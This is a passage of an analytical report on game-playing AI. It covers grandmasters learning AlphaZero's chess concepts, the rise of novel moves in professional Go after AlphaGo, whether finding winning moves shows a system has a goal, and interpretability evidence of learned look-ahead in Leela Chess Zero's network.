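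The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* tests the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors satisfied 92% of the test comparisons for a standard set of strategic themes, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Shifting the network's activations along a theme's vector also improved its play on puzzles about that theme. This is some evidence of causation, which ordinary probing doesn't provide, but it covers only known concepts.

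Most of the vectors were either familiar or useful in only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether a student network could learn the concept each vector represented. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

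The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They calculated the rank of each set of activations, or the number of independent directions it covers. In layer 19, just before the policy and value outputs separate, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The raw inputs had ranks of 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's positions weren't more varied to begin with.

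They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, taken first from the human games and then from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

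This procedure measures novelty without asking an expert, but its measure of human knowledge is weak. Both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the figure for human games shows only how that network responds to them and misses anything grandmasters know that the network doesn't encode. AlphaZero also trained on positions from its own games, which could explain part of the 5% difference in rank. A high novelty score shows that a concept is poorly represented in human play as AlphaZero encodes it, but a grandmaster may still have thought of it.

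### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, whom the preprint names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage used four puzzles per concept.

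| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, but that count includes the ones they went over again with the solutions, so each score is based on at most 16.

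The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, and one player accounts for five of the eleven extra answers. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If study had made no difference, a split at least as favourable as eight to two would happen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The counts above imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is much less certain than reported.

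There was also no control group. The researchers used random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison for the student network, but no grandmaster studied such positions before taking the second test. The players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, but with four per concept, the second set could easily have been less difficult by chance.

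A move was scored as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so an equally strong alternative counted as a failure. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero and may understate how much the players understood. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems a fair description.

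One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, further up the board, where Black can drive the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted time, because the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black has gained an extra pawn move.

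But that pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one line from AlphaZero's search, Black castles and the players exchange knights in the centre, where White's queen captures a pawn. Black then moves a knight to uncover an attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, and after the next exchange White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop. White carries on developing pieces without immediately winning the material back. The sacrifice leaves White better with Black's pawn on h6, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7.

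Grandmasters already knew how to provoke a pawn with a bishop and how to sacrifice a queen. The unfamiliar idea was provoking the pawn so that a slow queen sacrifice would work several moves later. After seeing the solution, one grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Even so, it's hard to say exactly what the concept is. A second puzzle for the same vector involves a quiet queen move and a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element isn't obvious. They describe it loosely as using tactical weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrict the opponent's, but that description would also fit much of ordinary chess.

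Another concept, about preferring space to material, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles. In the second test, he or she rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move aimed at keeping the extra material. AlphaZero's search continued past that reply because it rated the rook as badly placed.

### New moves in professional Go

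Go offers much more evidence, because collectors have recorded professional games for centuries. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.86 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

One study of professional Go games defines a game's novel move as the first to produce a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in its database. If an earlier game began with the same nine moves but none began with the same ten, the tenth is the novel move. A game gets a higher novelty score the earlier this move comes. To measure quality, the researchers had KataGo choose a move in every position, then compared the estimated chance of winning after that move with the estimated chance after the professional's move. If the estimates are 55% for KataGo's move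 and 52% for the professional's, the professional's move scores 97 out of 100.

Quality changed comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs. Novelty rose at the same time, even though the database keeps growing, which makes it harder to leave known sequences early.

New moves also improved relative to familiar ones. Before AlphaGo, they were on average 0.61 percentage points worse, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was about 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11. New moves were still slightly worse on average, so a new move was not necessarily a good one.

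The definition is objective, but it measures whether a sequence of moves is new, not whether the idea behind it is. Swapping the order of two standard moves can create a new sequence that leads to an old position. A brilliant idea at move 30 almost never counts, because 99% of games have already departed from every sequence in the database by move 21. Shin and colleagues can show that professionals departed from known sequences sooner, but not how many of the new moves contained a new strategy.

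### Invention or memory

A professional's move may be new to the database of human games and still come from a program the player studied at home. Shin and colleagues checked for this in several ways. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When they removed those moves, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Novelty also rose when they counted only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

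They also looked at positions that players were unlikely to have memorised. Quality improved between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game is already unique, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendation. Finally, they added to the database 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that any human move copied from those games would no longer count as new. The trend in novelty hardly changed.

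These tests make it unlikely that players were only reciting sequences, but they are weaker evidence of independent invention. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another program's first. At 60 moves a game, the added moves would cover only about 10,000 openings, and professionals explore many positions of their own choosing. A player can also remember a general lesson, such as that the early 3-3 invasion is good, and use judgment to apply it in a position no program has shown them.

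Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, give more weight to copying. They cite replays of human games from the past 300 years, in which players' moves gradually agree more often with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rises steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. They suggest that people are copying the programs' solutions and passing them on to one another.

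Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement. The best evidence that they did comes from a natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters*. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did, though the soldiers may also have had less time to practise. The review also describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality began to rise only after the release of a free program in early 2017. Move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more. AlphaGo's match against Lee had been public for about a year by then, which suggests that being able to analyse one's own positions with a program mattered more than watching a few famous games.

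Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied a longer period and found a smaller effect. He analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and concluded that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. He also found a surge of new openings in the early 20th century, when Go Seigen was experimenting, and a recent decline in diversity.

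The two results are compatible because Beheim focuses on the first two moves of a game. Professionals had long played those in the corners, and strong programs do the same. The changes AlphaGo inspired, such as the 3-3 invasion, come a few moves later, where Shin and colleagues' measure can detect them. The size of the change researchers find can therefore depend on how far into the game they look.

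Beheim also describes a strategy that disappeared without anyone refuting it on the board. In 1996 Go Seigen criticised the eighth move of a popular opening, and professionals soon stopped playing the move despite its respectable winning record. If professionals give up a sound move on the word of one master, some good moves may have been missing from human play because of authority and habit rather than because they were hard to imagine.

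### Unconceived or inconceivable

A strategy is unconceived if nobody has thought of it, and inconceivable if nobody could think of it. The grandmaster who missed the bishop move later solved two new puzzles on the same concept, which is modest evidence that the idea was only unconceived. Professional Go provides stronger evidence, because players improved in positions where they could not have memorised the answer.

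Neither result rules out strategies that people can't grasp. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, then chose puzzles suited to some of the world's best players. If AlphaZero uses concepts that no example can convey, the first filter would have removed them with the other candidates it rejected, 97.6% of the total. Most of those were probably familiar or useless, but the researchers didn't try to teach them to anyone.

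Some of AlphaZero's advantage also comes from calculation. A grandmaster can understand why the queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and still be unable to play such ideas reliably, because there isn't time to check every defence during a game. None of the studies found a strategy that experts still could not understand after seeing how it worked, though none was designed to look for one.

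## Does finding a new strategy show that a system has a goal?

People often treat move 37 as a sign that AlphaGo was trying to win. Few of them spell out the argument, but it would go roughly as follows:

1. AlphaGo did not copy the move from human players.
2. The move helped AlphaGo to win.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that something selected the move because it helped to win.
4. So AlphaGo has winning as a goal.

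Steps 1 and 2 are less certain for move 37 alone than its fame suggests, because AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and, according to KataGo's analysis, the move hardly changed the balance of the game. The argument is stronger if "the move" refers to all the unusual and effective moves in AlphaGo's games. Steps 1 and 2 are then fairly safe, and the dispute is about steps 3 and 4.

### Imitation, chance and selection

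Step 3 is a claim about explanations, and one way to test it is to compare likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. If the evidence is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under another, it favours the first by ten to one.

Three kinds of player might have produced move 37. One that plays each move as often as humans would has a probability of about 0.0001 of choosing it, according to Google's figure. One that picks at random from the 325 or so empty points has a probability of about 0.003. The third kind selects moves because they tend to win. KataGo's network gives move 37 a prior of roughly 0.25, which is a rough guide to how often such a player would choose it.

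| Player | Probability of playing move 37 | Probability of winning at least four games out of five against Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator as strong as Lee | 0.0001 | 0.19 |
| Random mover | 0.003 | practically zero |
| Strong player that selects for winning | 0.25 | 0.5, say |

Judged on the move alone, the random mover is about 30 times as good an explanation as the imitator. Novelty by itself is therefore poor evidence of a goal, because chance easily produces it.

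The match result rules out the random mover. If 10 of 250 legal moves were good enough at each turn, it would have a 4% chance of picking one and about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of doing so 20 times in a row. The result is much weaker evidence against the imitator. The table generously assumes that the imitator plays as well as Lee, which would give it a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Multiplying the probabilities in each row, which treats the move and the result as independent, favours selection over imitation by more than 6,000 to one.

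That figure is too high, because people singled out move 37 afterwards as the strangest move of the match. If the ten most likely moves again share 97% of the imitator's probability, it plays one of the other 315 or so on 3% of its turns. Each of those moves has a probability of about one in 10,000 on average, but the imitator has a 90% chance of playing at least one of them in a game of 75 moves a side, so moves this unlikely are common in its games.

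Nearly all of those moves would be bad, though. If three of the 315 are good, the imitator plays a good one in about 2% of its games. A single move that is both rare and good therefore favours selection over imitation by at most 50 to one, which is fairly weak evidence for step 3. Repeated success with such moves is strong evidence, because the imitator would play three of them in one game only about once in 600,000 games.

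Nobody needs to infer from AlphaGo's moves that it selects for winning, because DeepMind published the design, and the search favours moves that it estimates will win. The calculation shows how much an observer could infer from the moves alone, but it can't distinguish selection for winning from selection for something that nearly always accompanies winning.

Sceptics about move 37 often accept step 3 without noticing. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* offers the sceptical reading that the move was simply unexpected output from an algorithm designed to maximise its chances of winning. Such an algorithm selects moves because they help it win, so a sceptic who holds this view is objecting to step 4.

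### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, observed that a weak chess player facing Garry Kasparov can predict that Kasparov will win but can't predict his moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as he does. Similarly, a visitor getting a lift to the airport may not know which way the driver will turn at each junction, yet be confident of arriving. Both predictions rest on knowing what the person is trying to do and trusting them to be good at it.

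Yudkowsky imagines a chess opponent based on his own predictions of Kasparov's play. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each move, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. He has the same expectations about the computer's next move as he would about Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, Yudkowsky has probably missed something.

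This helps to explain the confusion over move 37. The commentators in Seoul had seen AlphaGo win only one game against Lee, so they could not yet tell whether its surprising moves were more likely to be blunders or good ideas they had missed.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objects that coins fit the same pattern even though they have no goals. We can predict that a long series of tosses will be close to half heads without being able to predict any single toss.

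Yudkowsky's imaginary computer opponent suggests an answer. On each turn, he gives its moves the same probabilities as Kasparov's, yet he expects opposite results, so his prediction must rest on something other than those probabilities. With coins, the chance of heads on each toss is enough to predict the total. There is also nothing to correct a disturbance to the coins. If someone adds a few hundred two-headed ones, the total isn't brought back towards half, whereas a driver who finds a street closed by roadworks takes another and still arrives.

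A thermostat's result is easier to predict than its actions. Nobody can say exactly when it will switch the heating on next week, because that depends on the weather and on who opens a window, but the room will stay at about 20 degrees because the thermostat corrects disturbances. If that is enough to count as having a goal, then AlphaGo has one, but so does a thermostat, which few people would call an agent. Yudkowsky himself preferred the broader term "optimization process" and applied it to natural selection as well as to intelligence.

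### Winning moves from a lookup table

Chess endgame tablebases are an even harder case for step 4. A tablebase is a file covering every possible position with a particular small set of pieces. It records whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play, and usually how many moves the win takes.

A program builds the file by working backwards from checkmate. It starts with every position in which Black is checkmated, then marks those in which White can give checkmate on the next move. Next it marks those in which every Black move leads to a position it has already marked, and it continues this way until it finds no more. Once it has done the same for Black's wins, the remaining positions are draws. To play, a computer looks up the positions its legal moves lead to and picks the move with the best result.

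These files have overturned some old expert opinions. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position that they judged a king and knight could hold against a king and two bishops. According to EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), every authority since then had agreed with them. The endgame expert John Roycroft showed in 1972 that the bishops could force the defender out of that position, but the defender seemed able to set it up again in another corner.

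In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out the whole ending of two bishops against a knight. Apart from a few quick draws, the bishops always win, though the win can take 66 moves without a capture. The chess endgame magazine EG notes that one stretch of about 23 moves appears in no book, and describes the play there as having "excruciating slowness and mystery" at times.

Stiller (1996) gives further cases in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*. Since 1634, writers had judged queen against two bishops to be a draw in general, until Thompson found a win in 71 moves. Stiller's own program found a position that takes 243 moves to win. His results also supported a forgotten claim by the Latvian analyst Friedrich Amelung that a rook and bishop should beat two knights. Max Euwe, a former world champion, had dismissed that claim in 1940. So a human expert had already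 proposed at least one of these surprising verdicts.

Tablebases satisfy the first three steps of the argument. Nobody copied their winning lines from human play, the moves win, and the tablebase lists them as winning because they lead to checkmate. Tablebases are also better than AlphaGo in one respect, since a correct one never makes a mistake in the positions it covers, which have only a few pieces. If step 4 followed from the other three, a tablebase would have the goal of winning. Most people would find that absurd, because a tablebase is a list of answers worked out beforehand.

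The long wins also show that the programmers set the target. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so many of the wins that Thompson and Stiller found would count as draws in a real game. The program worked backwards from checkmate, so the file listed the moves that force checkmate, however long they take. Later programmers had to change the calculation to account for the fifty-move rule, because nothing in the old file would have adjusted to it. The new calculation gave different verdicts for some of the same positions.

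A big enough lookup table could in principle reproduce every move AlphaGo would ever make. If the table has no goal, the moves alone can't show that AlphaGo has one. AlphaGo does work differently from a table, although we can't detect this from its moves. It can't store an answer for every Go position, so its networks have to generalise to positions they weren't trained on.

### What did the selecting?

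Another reply is that the tablebase does involve a goal, but the goal belongs to its builder or to the process that made it. Thompson wanted to know which positions were winning, and his program kept the moves that led to checkmate. The file only stores the result. On this view, there is a goal behind the new moves, but step 4 of the argument is wrong about whose goal it is.

Natural selection is a problem for this reply because it has no builder. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations this has produced wings and eyes that no one foresaw. Saying that natural selection "aims" at reproduction means only that it retains whatever reproduces. If having a goal means no more than that, finding a goal behind AlphaGo's moves tells us little about whether AlphaGo is an agent.

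Animal researchers have faced the same problem. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) describes Betty, a New Caledonian crow in a 2002 experiment at Oxford. Betty could use either a straight wire or a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, she bent the straight one into a hook and used that. She had very little experience with such material, so the researchers thought she might have understood hooks and planned the solution.

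However, Betty sometimes tried to use the wrong end of the tool, and later researchers found that New Caledonian crows naturally make hooked tools. So natural selection may account for much of what looked like Betty's own problem-solving. Halina adds that nobody has yet established whether the crows inherit a fixed routine or something more flexible. Bending the wire was new to the observers and it worked, but that didn't show whether Betty had planned it or was following an inherited habit.

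Move 37 shows that two systems can choose the same move in different ways. AlphaGo found it by searching during the game, despite its low prior probability, whereas KataGo's training had already made it a likely choice before any search. AlphaGo's process looks more like working out a solution, and KataGo's more like a habit.

So the argument shows that AlphaGo's moves were selected for winning, which meets this report's definition of goal-directed behaviour. It doesn't show whether the search, the training process or both did the selecting, and it gives no reason to think that the frozen network has a goal of its own. The goal could also be attributed to AlphaGo's designers. One of them, David Silver, told MIT Technology Review that such a system learns for itself how to achieve "the goals we set it".

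### Does creativity require an agent?

Silver also described learning from scratch as "almost the essence of creativity". If AlphaGo is creative, whether it must also be an agent depends on what creativity is.

The philosopher Margaret Boden defines creative ideas and artefacts as new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity. The least ambitious combines familiar ideas in new ways. The other two involve a conceptual space, her term for a disciplined way of thinking that some social group knows and values. Exploratory creativity produces something new within an existing space, while transformational creativity changes the space itself.

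Halina argues that there is a compelling case for crediting AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it radically changed how people think about Go. She suggests that teaching aids such as proverbs about the second line had made players rigid, much as people who see a box only as a container can miss that it could also be a shelf. AlphaGo moved beyond those habits by playing against itself.

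Her claim is right about the effect on players, but it's less clear that AlphaGo transformed the space it was searching. The board, the rules and the set of legal moves stayed the same throughout, and the program searched that set for winning moves, which looks more like exploration. The transformation was in how human players thought, which is the conceptual space in Boden's sense.

Surprise also depends on the audience. Halina quotes Lee as saying AlphaGo showed him that moves people thought creative were really conventional. Boden's definition of creativity covers tablebases as well as AlphaGo, because Thompson's winning lines were new, surprising and valuable. They also changed how experts understood the ending. Creativity in this sense depends on what is produced, so it doesn't require an agent.

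Berys Gaut argues that creativity also requires what he calls flair, which roughly means that the maker has a relevant purpose and some understanding, and doesn't succeed by accident or by mechanical search alone. He thinks AI lacks flair and so isn't creative. Helliwell argues in *Can AI Create with flair?* that AI could have flair.

Calling AlphaGo creative doesn't support step 4. If Gaut's condition is right, calling it creative already assumes that it has a purpose, so we can't use its creativity to prove that it has one. If Boden's definition is enough, AlphaGo can be creative without having a purpose.

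Animal psychology offers a more useful comparison, because its researchers study how an animal reaches a solution. Halina identifies two abilities that they associate with insight. One is mentally simulating actions before performing them, and she thinks AlphaGo's tree search resembles this. The other is general understanding that carries over from one kind of problem to another, which AlphaGo lacks. In Tibetan Go, for instance, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a scoring bonus. A human player can learn that rule and start competing for the corners, but AlphaGo's networks would keep evaluating positions by the rules they trained on.

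Someone who wants to win will usually play differently once they learn that the conditions for winning have changed. But AlphaGo's choice of moves is tied to the kind of win it trained on, much as Thompson's file was tied to checkmate without a move limit. Retraining could give AlphaGo a different target, but its designers would have to decide to do that.

Hassabis sets a higher standard for creativity in his 2026 essay. He calls move 37 a glimpse of what AI might do, but thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. Inventing such a game is much harder, partly because no rule determines whether the inventor has succeeded. AlphaGo could learn from millions of clear wins and losses, but an inventor has to judge what would be worth playing.

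Even so, a program that met Hassabis's standard might not have a goal of its own. If its designers found a way to score games for depth and elegance, it could search for high-scoring games much as AlphaGo searched for winning moves. Go has no known inventor. It may have become the game Hassabis admires without anyone designing it, as generations of players kept the rules they enjoyed.

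## Does the system plan, or does it recognise patterns?

Before every move, AlphaZero's tree search compares possible continuations, which looks like planning by almost any standard. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give three conditions for planning: a system must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The search meets all three, because it builds lines of play, scores the positions they lead to, and uses the scores to pick a move.

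But engineers wrote the search, and the network inside it might only recognise familiar kinds of position. So it is unclear whether the planning is the system's own, and whether the network plans at all without the search.

### Planning that engineers wrote

Where an ability came from is a poor test of whose it is. People inherit much of their ability to think ahead and learn the rest from others, and a chess student whose teacher told them to check every capture before moving is still planning when they do so. This weakens the objection that AlphaZero plans only as a pocket calculator does arithmetic, by carrying out a procedure that somebody else worked out. The engineers also supplied only the procedure. AlphaZero's search, relying on evaluations the network had learned from self-play, found that provoking a pawn to h6 would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

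The sceptic's better argument is that the search is rigid. A student can drop a habit learned from a teacher, or imagine a checkmate they would like to reach and reason backwards from it. AlphaZero uses the same rule in every position to choose which moves to explore. Leela Chess Zero can stop searching early once no other move can overtake the most-visited one, but its programmers wrote that rule too. They could also replace the search and keep the same network.

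This makes the search an inflexible kind of planning, but the combined system still plans, because the search is part of it and determines its moves. The search is not evidence that the frozen network plans, since the network might produce its priors and evaluations by recognising patterns.

### How strong is the network without search?

AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was nearly as strong as the full program that beat Fan Hui. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's policy network, run just once per position, reached a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess, and that two newer Leela networks were already stronger.

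The bots that Sandmann and colleagues ran with the same model were rated about 300 to 500 points lower. Part of the gap may arise because their bots chose the first five moves of each game at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, to vary the openings. A bot's rating on the site also depends on which opponents it plays. Even the lower ratings are higher than those of most people who play there.

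Strong play alone doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. It could rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that apply to the position on the board without representing what happens next. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to recognise their shape without working out what the knight will capture. There is also some evidence that networks of this type add up the results of many shallow computations, which would be consistent with using a large collection of such rules.

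The alternative to pattern recognition is learned look-ahead, in which the network uses future moves to choose the present one. Both could produce the same moves, so researchers have to examine the network's internal computation to tell them apart.

### Looking for future moves inside Leela

The Leela network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a list of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists through 15 layers. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which carry information between squares. A head gives a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other.

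Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins. They discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong. That left about 22,500 puzzles hard enough to make look-ahead likely.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

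They tested this with activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that alters which move is best. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones.
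4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much less probable the right move has become.

The researchers chose changes that had a large effect on the main network's output but little effect on the weaker network's. A shallow rule should be mostly unaffected by such a change, so the patching is more likely to detect look-ahead.

Replacing the activations for the third move's destination had its largest effect about two thirds of the way through the network, where it was equivalent, on average, to the right move's probability falling from 50% to 13%. The first move's destination and the altered square also mattered, as one would expect. For the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

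This shows that the network's choice depends on more than the squares involved in its immediate move. But a sceptic could reply that h4 matters because of some feature of the current position, such as the open line between h4 and the king.

Attention ablation, which means setting part of the network's attention to zero and seeing what changes, tests the sceptic's reply more directly. Jenner and colleagues found one attention head, late in the network, that often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. They set the single weight connecting those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the whole network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

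They also found heads whose weights follow the way a particular piece moves. Some connect squares a knight's move apart, and others follow the lines of a rook or bishop. In the puzzle above, the rook hasn't reached h4 yet. The researchers therefore blocked information leaving the third move's destination, but only in heads that matched the piece due to arrive there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested this way, the right move's probability fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect. This difference is hard to explain with a rule about what stands on the square now.

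The third method was a probe like those researchers used to find chess concepts in AlphaZero, except that it compared the activations of two squares at a time. Given the first move's destination, it identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights. The paper's abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the detailed results give it for the destination square alone. This result alone would show only a correlation, but patching and ablation had already shown that the same square affects the choice.

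Together, these experiments make it very likely that Leela's network uses future moves in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers kept only hard puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of those puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the winning line, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares it with other lines.

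### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for look-ahead to later moves. He found signs of the fifth move and fainter signs of the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. His probes were less accurate for moves further ahead and did poorly on the seventh, though still better than probes on a random network.

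Cruz then tested whether the network represents more than one line at once. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. When he replaced the activations for the third move's destination in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is evidence against the idea that the network chooses a first move and only then works out the continuation. But two moves were almost tied in these puzzles, so the result can't show how many lines the network represents in an ordinary position.

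Some of Cruz's other results look more like pattern recognition. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. It also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a different head was more active in the rest. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz admits that he can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

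The same head seems to respond to its characteristic pattern whether the pattern occurs on the first move of a line or on the third. This counts against the idea that the network has memorised a separate rule for each depth. It also roughly fits a procedure that the network can reapply further down a line, although it could reflect a general rule about captures.

### Right moves that the network drops

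Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's network can find a winning line but doesn't play the first move of that line.

The last stage of the network turns the final layer's activations into move probabilities. The researchers also applied this stage to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, which shows roughly what the network would play if the later layers added nothing. In a tournament between these versions, the one that used only the input was rated 351, one from halfway through about 1,000, the one from the penultimate layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268. The last layer therefore makes the network play much better on average.

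In some puzzles, though, an intermediate layer ranks the right move first, but the final output ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles, using the same tests of difficulty as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier right moves had been played. The network can therefore continue the winning line if someone else starts it.

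The large number comes from searching a huge collection. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%. The paper's other percentages imply that about 450 of the remaining 1,140 were forgotten. For the rest, the right answer never appeared at any layer.

In one puzzle, Black can win material by first sacrificing a rook. The probability of the sacrifice reached 88% in the eleventh of the network's 15 layers and was still 61% in the second-to-last, but fell to 12% in the final output. Two rook moves that gave nothing up ranked higher, at 40% and 23%.

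The network's value output, or value head, gave a different result when the researchers ran it on the position after each move. It put the chance of winning at 97.9% after the sacrifice and below 1% after either of the two rook moves. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the network's choice.

This result doesn't show that the network had evaluated the sacrifice as winning when it rejected it. The researchers had to make each move and run the network again on the resulting position, which is what a search does. When they ran it on the position before the sacrifice, the same value head gave Black a 72% chance of losing. The network can often recognise a won position once it is on the board, but its evaluation one move earlier may not reflect that.

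The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and so did the attention weight that links it to the first move's destination. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles the network solved. The patching and ablation effects were also somewhat smaller, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute partly to the network giving the right move less probability before the intervention. Look-ahead seems to work in much the same way in both groups, though the match isn't exact, so most of these failures probably don't come from a missing look-ahead mechanism.

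A learned preference for safe play seems to override it. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers used Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats to measure what kind of move each layer favoured. Earlier layers favoured attack, and later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

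To test whether this shift caused the failures, they used steering, which moves a layer's activations in a chosen direction. When they steered the penultimate layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

Steering is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may do more than uncover a suppressed answer. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so pushing the network towards aggression will help it solve many of them, whatever it has worked out. With steering, the network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

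Leela's policy network would have learned to play the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up in training, so training on them doesn't explain its preference for the safe moves. The network learns to match the visit counts of a search, and when the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the right move. Playing safe is probably a good general rule that the network also applies to positions where the rule is wrong.

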